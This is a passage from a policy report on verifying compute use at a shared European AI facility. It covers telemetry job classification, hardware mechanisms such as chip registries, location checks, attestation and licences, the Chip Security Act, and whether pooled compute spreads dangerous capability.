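Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp have since distinguished training from a range of non-AI work, but only on one chip, with no other customer's work mixed in.

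Accuracy falls with all these methods when users try to hide their work.

### Mining and password cracking

Research centres became interested in recognising jobs partly because people were misusing their machines. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) mentions researchers caught in 2014 mining cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. Copos and Peisert put one power meter on a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded power use during scientific test programs, each run 50 times.

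Accuracy varied widely between programs. With nothing else running on the rack, the software made no errors in identifying three of the ten programs it could test. But only 17 per cent of its reports of one sorting program were correct. Programs that used a lot of the machine's capacity were easiest to recognise, and the software still identified one of them about 93 per cent of the time with ten others running.

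Copos and Peisert suggested raising an alert whenever a job resembled none of the known programs, so that staff could examine its code. This is practical at a research centre where 10 to 50 programs account for most of the work. At an AI facility, where customers change their code constantly, unfamiliar jobs would be common and the alerts would soon overwhelm staff.

In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) tried to recognise programs so that operators could block cryptocurrency mining and password cracking. Sandia National Laboratories, which took part in the work, reported an F-score above 95 per cent in tests that included cryptocurrency miners. The F-score falls if software misses jobs or raises false alarms. Berti (2020) studied how to use hundreds of different measurements to detect password cracking on a machine at Cineca in Italy.

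Staff can sometimes recognise what a job is doing without a classifier. At Clemson University in the United States, staff noticed that a computer's processor load stayed high even when its users weren't working, and the cause turned out to be cryptocurrency mining, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

Mining is a convenient target because research centres forbid it for any purpose, so staff who recognise a mining job know it breaks the rules. But many customers come to an AI facility to train models, so recognising training there matters only if the customer has declared something else or nothing.

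### Why the type of job doesn't reveal its purpose

The experiments show that software can usually distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work, and can recognise many programs it has encountered before. None tested whether software can determine why someone is running a job.

Suppose two teams train the same protein-design network on the same number of chips, one with data about medicines and the other with data about toxins. The chips perform the same steps in the same order, with the same pauses for communication and dips in power. There is no obvious reason why the traces should differ in a way that would let an operator tell the two jobs apart.

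The MIT recordings include 39 jobs with SchNet and 33 with DimeNet, two networks that predict the properties of molecules. An operator that recognised either network would have good reason to think that the customer was doing chemistry, but wouldn't know whether the molecules were drugs or nerve agents.

Traces reflect how a program uses the chip, which has little to do with the program's subject. *Minos* (2026) sorts jobs by power use and performance, and it puts the protein-folding program OpenFold in the same "mixed" group as a materials simulation. A shock-wave simulation changes groups when it runs on a larger problem. The study also includes DeePMD, which uses a neural network inside a molecular simulation. A detector with separate categories for AI and science would have trouble classifying it.

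Telemetry is still useful for checking what a customer has said. If the Lisbon start-up declares that it will only run a finished model on legal documents, and the readings indicate three weeks of training on 1,000 chips, the operator can ask the start-up to explain the discrepancy. But deciding whether a biology project is dangerous takes an expert reviewer.

### Why an operator should check size first

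Consider a hypothetical facility that runs 100,000 jobs in a year, of which 10 are large training runs that nobody has declared. A detector catches 95 per cent of the undeclared runs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other jobs. If the operator applies it to everything:

runs caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

Only about one alarm in 210 would be real. At an hour per alarm, checking them all would take one employee more than a year. Suppose instead that the operator applies the detector only to the 200 jobs with the most chip-hours, and that these include all 10 undeclared runs. The false alarms fall to 190 × 0.02, or about 4.

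| | All 100,000 jobs | The 200 largest jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobs checked | 99,990 | 190 |
| False alarms | About 2,000 | About 4 |
| Undeclared runs caught, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.5 per cent | 71 per cent |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. The difference comes from how rare undeclared runs are among the jobs it examines. Expecting a detector that catches 95 per cent of cases to be right in 95 per cent of its alarms is called the base-rate fallacy. With the 3.06 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 3,060 false alarms for all jobs and 6 for the largest 200.

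Sorting by size works because nobody can do a large training run with few chip-hours, whatever the user calls the job. But if a team splits a run between accounts, the operator has to add up the chip-hours. Copos and Peisert's results also suggest that recognition works best on large jobs.

The operator can narrow the search further by using the declarations. If customers have declared 150 of the 200 largest jobs as training, the operator already knows what those are and can apply the detector to only the other 50. If 40 of those 50 are harmless, it can expect less than one false alarm.

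These figures assume one verdict per job, but detectors produce many. A four-day job contains 11,520 periods of 30 seconds, and at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate about 350 of them would look like training even if the job were something else. An operator that reacted to any single period would suspect nearly every long job. It should look at the share of periods flagged, which evens out random errors but doesn't help with an unusual program that resembles training throughout.

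Screening jobs by size first leaves small ones largely unexamined. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training compute is useful for a first screening but not enough by itself, because developers can also gain capability by using more compute when they run a finished model. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous while far below the top 200 in size. Lowering the cut-off to include such models would bring back the false alarms without showing which models were dangerous, so the facility would have to catch those projects when it reviews applications.

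### Privacy, trade secrets and the host state

Customers may object to this monitoring even if nobody opens their files. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier uses only physical effects of computing and has no access to model weights, training data or settings, but an observer can infer more from those effects. Tang and colleagues could usually tell from seven simple sensors which of 26 networks was running. The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for depends partly on the size of the model and on how the developer divides the work among chips, both of which a competitor would like to know.

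Finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical traces to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from how certain language models route work between their internal parts. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be used for industrial espionage, and its recordings would need protection.

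One remedy is to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256. *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (2021) reports F-scores above 95 per cent using only the first two minutes of a single measurement, although the task was recognising known programs, not detecting training. The operator could also run the classifier on site, keep the result and delete the readings after a short period in which it could be disputed. Checking only the 200 largest jobs would leave 99.8 per cent of jobs out of the analysis.

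Jakobsche and colleagues tested their system on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, with 12 users who had agreed to be monitored and who ran 13,448 jobs. The system computes a fingerprint of each program file. Similar programs have similar fingerprints, so staff can recognise a renamed or slightly altered program without keeping a copy. The researchers anonymised the users in their analysis, but the system also records which software libraries a program loads, which is more intrusive than reading a power meter. Voluntary monitoring also can't enforce a rule, because anyone with something to hide can decline to take part.

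None of these experiments addresses member states' worry that monitoring could reveal their companies' secrets to the host country. If the host's security services can demand the operator's records, they could also demand its telemetry and learn roughly how a foreign company is training a large model. Members will want enough monitoring to catch one another's undeclared runs without revealing those secrets to the host.

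Inspectors may also doubt that the host's readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody has tampered with the readings, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current chips offer little telemetry that outsiders can trust. Chips that sign their readings might help, or inspectors could install their own meters. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that a probe on each chip would require physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. A meter on the building's power supply is much easier to install and reveals less about any one customer, but that also means it can't show whose run it has detected.

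A joint team from several member states could run the classifier inside the facility, which would keep the telemetry in the EU as the Gigafactory rules require. The team could then report only the size and type of each flagged job to all members. It would also need readings from the host's own jobs, including those of its defence ministry, because other members are unlikely to accept monitoring that exempts the host.

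## Engineering studies of checks built into the hardware

Members who doubt the host's readings will want evidence that the host can't easily fake. Engineers have proposed several ways to get it from the chips and cables. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they were to use, as deployable, near-term or requiring R&D. Deployable mechanisms have a production system or a working prototype, near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research, and those requiring R&D are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari took the ratings from published studies and ran no tests.

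| Mechanism | What it can show | Ansari's rating | What people have built or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips should be at a site | Near-term | Inventory logs at data centres with advance US approval |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are there on the day | Deployable | In use |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | Near-term | A simple prototype on the H100, and Nvidia software |
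| Remote attestation | Which chip it is and what software it has loaded | Near-term, but requires R&D to withstand a hostile state | A feature of the H100 |
| Re-running part of a job | That the declared training produced the declared weights | Requires R&D | Exact re-runs of inference |
| Network monitors | What data entered and left | Not rated | Designs on paper |
| Renewable licences | Nothing, but they let somebody stop a chip | Requires R&D | Designs on paper |

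Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. They chose inspections and location checks, supported by a registry, and did not choose any of the last three methods in the table.

### Counting the chips

In a registry, each chip gets an entry when it leaves the factory, and its owners report every later sale, move or disposal. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. But a registry contains only what owners report, and somebody can copy a serial number onto another chip. Tiny manufacturing differences could identify a chip more reliably, though Ansari notes that this needs more research.

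Inspectors check the registry against the racks. They don't need to look at every chip. If 1 per cent of a site's 75,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would probably include at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The sample can't reveal chips that nobody registered, for example in a second hall. To find them, inspectors would have to walk through the whole building and ask what each power line feeds. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it concentrated on individual facilities.

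People can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of anyone accompanying them and to test that the machines work. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and have it sign a random number with its secret key, which a replica can't do.

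Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can cover one another as well as the doors, so that if someone tampers with one, another records it.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to an embassy or similar office. They consider this highly effective, and it would cause little disruption. At an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 75,000 chips would replace about 340 a year, more than the 240 that twenty random requests a month would remove. The method makes most sense for scattered or resold chips, since an inspector at a shared facility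 can walk to the rack.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal travels both ways, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres. If the server is in Madrid, the chip could be in Valencia or Lisbon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how inspectors can narrow the area by combining the distances from several servers.

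Signal timing is better at ruling out locations than at finding the right one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies it to rented cloud chips, rejecting any claimed location that the signal could not have reached in time. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. Inspectors therefore need to know the actual locations of the measuring points they use.

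An owner can delay the replies, but this only makes the chip's location less certain. Speeding them up is more useful to a smuggler. Signals on ordinary internet routes travel slower than light, so inspectors have to allow extra time, and a chip with a fast private line could be much further away than they think. A smuggler could also take over one of the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if somebody extracts a chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

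Researchers have made a rudimentary version of these hardware checks work on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a full system at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same earlier study they do, but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Either amount is small compared with the €4–5 billion cost of a Gigafactory.

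#### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. In December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia describes its fleet software as opt-in, so an honest operator could use it to show that its chips haven't moved, but a smuggler would leave it off.

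#### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some such check compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by July its supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Act along with other chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last the negotiators needed and predicts the final text within days. The Act was not yet law in early December.

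*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department could choose location pings or on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which gives owners time to prepare. If the law passes this winter, the requirement should take effect before the first Gigafactories open, so those facilities would probably have to comply from the start.

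The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The H100 prototype makes Foster's account believable, but it doesn't show how well the method would resist smugglers.

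The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of allied countries. In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the law as requiring a kill switch, so a chipmaker could still add one.

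### Remote attestation

Nvidia puts a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it loads firmware only if the firmware has a valid signature. An inspector can then send the chip a random number and receive a signed statement that identifies the chip and its firmware. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old statement.

This is good evidence that a particular genuine chip is running a particular program, but like power readings, it doesn't show what the work is for. A more ambitious use is to run a job in a protected area of the chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer could then prove, for example, that the job stayed below a compute limit or passed a safety test, without revealing the weights. Ansari considers this use still a matter for research.

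Ansari also reported that this protection did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, which would exclude all frontier training. That report relied on older studies, and Nvidia had suggested adding the feature in its next generation, so a buyer should check what the newest chips can do.

Everyone who relies on attestation has to trust the vendor, which installs the keys and signs the software, and has to trust that the chip's owners can't extract its key. The H100's protections were meant for cloud customers who share a machine, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have broken some protected-computing features on commercial processors.

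This matters at a shared facility because the host state has physical possession of the chips. Ansari thinks a state could open and alter individual chips but not thousands of them, because that would take too long and leave traces. An inspector who can later take a few chips apart may therefore be enough to deter tampering. A software flaw or a back door added at the factory would be worse, because either could affect every chip at once.

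### Re-running part of a training job

In 2021, researchers proposed that developers save a model's weights at intervals during training and list the data used between saves. An inspector can then start from one saved version, repeat the training and check whether the result matches the next saved version.

Yonadav Shavit turned this into a scheme for regulators in 2023. As Ansari describes it, software on the chips would regularly save the weights and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hashes would go to a server that the inspectors trust, so the developer could not alter the record later. Inspectors would take logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the training. Shavit thought that a purely mathematical proof would need too much computing and proposed doing the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.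 He left secure and efficient protocols to future work, and three years later Ansari still listed them as needing R&D.

Suppose a team trains a model with a trillion weights on 75,000 H100s for twelve days and saves it every half hour. That makes 576 saved versions. At two terabytes each they take up about 1,150 terabytes, and several times more with the temporary values that training also needs. If the neutral cluster has 1,000 H100s, repeating a single half-hour segment takes it:

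75,000 / 1,000 × 0.5 hours = 37.5 hours

Checking ten segments would take more than two weeks, so the inspectors could confirm a run afterwards but would be too slow to intervene while it was going on. They could speed this up by borrowing part of the big machine, but they would then be relying on the host's chips, which are what they are supposed to check.

A repeated calculation can also give a slightly different answer, because chips round numbers and the order of the operations may vary. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a dishonest developer can hide things within the allowed difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors can reproduce inference exactly if they know enough about the software and hardware setup. They don't need the same chip, since software can imitate the rounding of several Nvidia chips.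 Cankaya tested this and published the code, but the test covered running finished models, not training them.

Re-running declared work also makes a power meter more useful. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100s and found that someone who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the declared capacity. Re-running the declared work under the strictest conditions reduced the limit to about 6 per cent.

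These checks confirm that a declared run took place as described, but they don't exclude a second, undeclared run on other chips. To rule that out, inspectors need to account for every chip's time or watch what leaves the building.

### Monitors on the network links

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that passes through it and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that it gives the same output, without showing the contents to the inspectors.

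The inspectors don't have to check every record. If 0.1 per cent were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

A dishonest operator might try to hide information where the hashes don't capture it, such as in the intervals between data packets or in spare header fields. The gateway therefore changes the timing and replaces certain fields with random numbers, which both sides generate together so that neither can choose them. The gateway could also secretly send the operator's trade secrets to the inspectors, so a passive glass splitter on the inspectors' cable gives the operator a copy of everything they receive. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which makes it attractive to countries that don't trust one another's chips.

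Cankaya and colleagues have so far only designed the device, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would stop the results of a secret job from leaving over the monitored links, but it wouldn't prevent the job itself. Someone would also have to watch the building, since a person could otherwise carry the results out on a drive.

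The gateway was designed for a site that answers customers' questions with text. Users of a shared research facility would instead bring in huge datasets and take out whole models. Two terabytes of weights can pass through a link of 100 gigabits per second in under three minutes. Keeping every byte for later checks would require about 1,080 terabytes of storage for each day that one such link is full in one direction. The facility could require users to keep their own data, but a company that goes bankrupt or leaves the project might not do so.

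Monitors can also sit closer to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps on the connections between servers, or between a chip and its memory, which record random samples of the data. Inspectors would then re-run small pieces of the calculation. This method reveals more about what the machines are doing than a gateway at the edge of the site, but it needs far more devices and places them closer to users' secrets.

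### Chips that need a licence

A renewable licence is a signed message that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. The chip sends a random number to the licence issuer, which signs it and sends it back. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which runs down as it computes. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero.

In one design that Ansari discusses, each chip has thousands of small blocks that check licences independently and can each disable part of the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another design, which adds security hardware that would also support location checks. In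 Ansari's description of this approach, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip, and can destroy the chip's secrets if somebody breaks the seal.

A milder version slows the chip to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expires. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. At a very large site, 1 per cent may still be too much, because 75,000 H100s slowed to that level could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months.

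The allowance could also be used to measure computation against a reporting threshold without relying on the operator's logs. Chips like the H100 already count their operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults and are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A new facility could avoid much of the wait for adoption by buying only chips with secure counters, if a chipmaker were willing to produce them.

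Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a policy that would combine licences with fixed limits on each chip's total operations and a worldwide registry, so that governments could pause large training runs everywhere. They acknowledge that parts of the hardware aren't ready. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip can connect. If it became law and applied to exports, a European facility might need continuing American permission to run its machines.

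### What the members would learn

An operator with access to the building learns little from hardware evidence. The members who need it are those who suspect the operator or the host of lying.

Suppose the host's defence ministry secretly uses 10,000 of a site's 75,000 H100s for a month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in that time. The operator cooperates and tells the other members that the chips were under repair.

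| Evidence | What the other members would find |
|---|---|
| Registry and inspection | Every chip present |
| Signal delay | Every chip in the right place |
| Remote attestation | 10,000 chips that sent no statement, or whose software doesn't match the repair story |
| Re-running | Nothing wrong with the declared runs |
| Network monitor | Unexplained traffic if the ministry sends the weights out, nothing if it uses the model on site |
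| Joint licence | A request that they could refuse |

Counting and locating chips are the most mature methods, but they address smuggling and would not help detect the secret use of chips that stay in place. Attestation would do better if the members required regular reports from every chip. The operator would then have to explain why 13 per cent of the machine was not reporting, when the annual replacement rate at the American centre was below half a per cent. Even this would only raise a suspicion, which the members would need the right to investigate.

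The right to inspect should include visits by a team from several member states, excluding the host. When it arrives, the team could pick serial numbers at random and have those chips sign a random number on the spot. Nobody can move 10,000 chips overnight, so a day's notice would have little effect on the chip count. But the operator can stop a computing job and delete its files in minutes. To catch undeclared work, inspectors would need signed records from the weeks before the visit, kept somewhere the operator can't alter them.

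### Who holds the keys

Each chip's secret key comes from the factory, and the vendor vouches for it. Members can't take over that role unless they make their own chips. The vendor can also sign new software that changes what a chip reports. Members could insist on approving each update, but this would delay security repairs. If chips with licences existed, a separate key would sign the licences, and the members could decide who holds that key.

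If the vendor held the licence key, it could keep the system working more easily than anyone else, but it must obey its own country's laws. In a trade dispute, an American government might order it to let the licences lapse. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject this dependence, and thinks better engineering would not remove the objection, because it is political.

Giving the key to the host would achieve little, because the host can already switch off the electricity and the other members wanted the licence so that they could stop the host. The same applies to the operator, although it needs to be able to suspend an ordinary user at once.

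Several members could hold the key jointly, so that a licence is valid only if enough of them sign it. Ansari calls this speculative, because nobody has built a prototype and it is unclear what should happen if a government doesn't answer. The number of signatures makes a large difference. Suppose five members each answer on time in 99 per cent of cases, independently of one another. If all five have to sign, about 4.9 per cent of renewals fail:

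1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 per cent

Requiring every member to sign each daily renewal would stop the machine needlessly about 18 times a year and give each member a veto over everyone else's work. If any three signatures were enough, about one renewal in 100,000 would fail. The real failure rate would be higher, since a public holiday or a cyberattack can affect several governments at once.

The length of a licence determines how quickly the members can stop a run. With weekly licences, a team using the whole machine could start and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP before the next renewal. Shorter licences give the members more control but make the machine more dependent on every member responding at each renewal.

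Until such chips exist, the members could put the same rule into the software that assigns jobs to machines. The software would hold any job above the reporting threshold until three of five members had signed. An operator that controls the software could bypass the rule, so it wouldn't stop the defence ministry in the example. But an honest operator wouldn't have to decide alone, and the members would find out whether they can agree on approvals before anyone builds the rule into a chip.

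### Reports to a foreign vendor

Nvidia's location software relies on Nvidia's own servers to receive replies from the chips. Each reply identifies a chip and shows that it is switched on, and replies from a whole site could reveal how much of the site is in use. The Gigafactory tender requires telemetry to stay in the EU, so an operator that sent these replies to an American company might break its contract. But if the Commerce Department made the replies a condition of export, an operator that refused to send them might get no chips.

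The members could run the measuring servers themselves, inside the EU, and check the chips' signatures there with the vendor's public certificates. This would satisfy the members but perhaps not the Americans, who would have to trust the European servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could measure its own distance from known servers and report only that it "is in an allowable area". The United States would then not learn the chip's exact location, but it would still receive a signal from each chip. The stronger hardware needed to make these reports trustworthy is not yet available.

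An on-site audit would avoid sending any telemetry. The auditor could report to Washington that all 300 chips in a sample were present without disclosing what they were doing. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to accept this, but sending American inspectors into a European public facility would prompt the same objection that India made in the 1980s. European auditors with American accreditation would be easier to accept, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, the United States has no system for accrediting them.

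## Theoretical arguments on whether shared compute spreads dangerous capability

A shared facility might spread dangerous capability even if good hardware evidence convinces its members that nobody is breaking its rules, because its purpose is to let more countries use frontier machines. Supporters and critics of shared facilities argue from costs, incentives and the history of nuclear energy.

### The case for pooling

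The boldest proposals would replace all frontier projects with one. *Taking control* (2023) calls for a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure organisation that would be the only one allowed to do critical frontier research. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do essentially all the work people do. A worldwide cap on compute would limit everyone else, so MAGIC's researchers would not have to race. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more cautiously that AI development may be easier to keep safe and secure if much of it happens in one international institution.

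This benefit depends on closing or restricting the alternatives, because the facility's rules bind only its own users and developers could otherwise train elsewhere. The EU has no plan to restrict other facilities, so a Gigafactory would be one more place to train.

Sharing compute could also give countries less reason to build their own machines. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Ten countries that split the cluster equally would pay about $2 billion each. The projections extrapolate from past growth rates, and Abecassis and colleagues advise caution in using them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a US-led partnership of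 allies could complement or replace national projects, including EuroHPC JU's.

Members of a shared facility would also risk losing access if they broke its rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could offer its technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Compute time suits this bargain because the operator can stop supplying it at once. But the more credible the threat of being cut off, the more reason members have to keep their national machines in reserve.

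### The case against

A shared facility would train scientists from every member country in frontier AI methods, and its members would probably want copies of the models. Abecassis and colleagues point out that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to withhold technology altogether. They count this as an advantage over control by one state, but it is a disadvantage if the technology is dangerous.

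Military use is also part of the attraction. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces. A facility that admits some defence work could make it easier to hide more of it, since power readings and other traces don't show what a training run is for.

The effect on theft is less clear. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, compare a single Western project with several. One project has fewer security systems that can fail and more money to spend on each, but is a more valuable target and may attract stronger attacks sooner. They think centralisation would probably keep out most thieves but might not stop China, which has the resources and would have more reason to try. They tentatively oppose centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power.

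Someone could also physically attack a shared facility. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. Such an attack would not spread dangerous capability, but it could deprive every member of compute at once.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one signatory, and that creating it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination.

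### What the members would have done otherwise

Suppose that each country holding the weights of a frontier model has a 2 per cent chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. If ten countries each train their own model, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent

If ten countries train one model together and each takes a copy home, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 18 per cent, assuming each copy has an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen. The chance is the same if each country trains its own model. But if none of them could have trained such a model alone, sharing has raised the chance from zero to 18 per cent. If they keep the only copy at the shared facility, the chance is 2 per cent, or somewhat more if the facility attracts more capable thieves. The 2 per cent figure is invented, because nobody has reliable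 data on how often such thefts succeed.

The evidence on what countries could do alone is better. Abecassis and colleagues cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI for October 2025 of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. They conclude that no mid-sized economy could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy.

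This conclusion helps the economic case for sharing but weakens the security case. If the members could not have built frontier programmes on their own, a shared facility adds one such programme rather than preventing ten.

Members that train models at a shared facility might have obtained similar ones without it, by downloading open models. Abecassis and colleagues put open models three months behind the best closed ones in one passage and more than six months behind in another. If the lag stays that short, the facility only gives its members such models a little sooner. But Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to start blocking the release of the most dangerous models, and the facility would then make a much larger difference.

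### The nuclear fuel comparison

Governments have debated a similar bargain over nuclear energy since the 1940s, because enrichment plants can make material for bombs as well as fuel. Two early American proposals much like MAGIC, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, while another also cites secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty.

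A similar objection would apply to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres to make the project acceptable to Washington. China may see this arrangement much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

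#### Guaranteed supply

Later nuclear proposals were more modest. In the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group considered guaranteeing enrichment services to countries that agreed not to build their own plants. The group also considered jointly owned plants and listed five risks with close equivalents in AI.

| Risk at a shared nuclear plant | Equivalent at a shared AI facility |
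|---|---|
| Diversion of material | Compute goes to an undeclared run |
| Theft of material | Someone copies the weights |
| Spread of know-how | Staff take training methods home |
| Secret parallel programme | A member uses those methods on a hidden national machine |
| Breakout by the host | The host expels foreign staff and keeps the machines |

The expert group cited two joint companies as successes. At Urenco, the partners shared the technology under the supervision of a joint government committee, though A. Q. Khan still took centrifuge designs. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and delivered it to the countries that had helped pay for the plant. The group thought this arrangement limited all the proliferation risks because the partners received fuel but not the technology.

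An AI facility patterned on Eurodif would train models in one place and let members use them, but would not share the weights or training methods. This would limit proliferation well, but it would disappoint members that had joined to train their own scientists.

A guarantee also has to be believable. Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif in the 1970s, never received any enriched uranium from it, and later built its own enrichment plants. Iran may have wanted its own plants anyway, but it could cite Eurodif as evidence that foreign suppliers were unreliable.

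The Congressional Research Service (2012) lists several schemes to make the supply of nuclear fuel more reliable, including an IAEA fuel bank and a Russian fuel reserve at Angarsk. Most buyers have little need for these schemes because they can already choose among suppliers. The IAEA's experts noted that one power plant in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. Buyers of frontier compute have less choice, because most of the machines are in one country and very few companies supply the leading chips. A guarantee of compute might therefore be worth more to a government than a guarantee of fuel.

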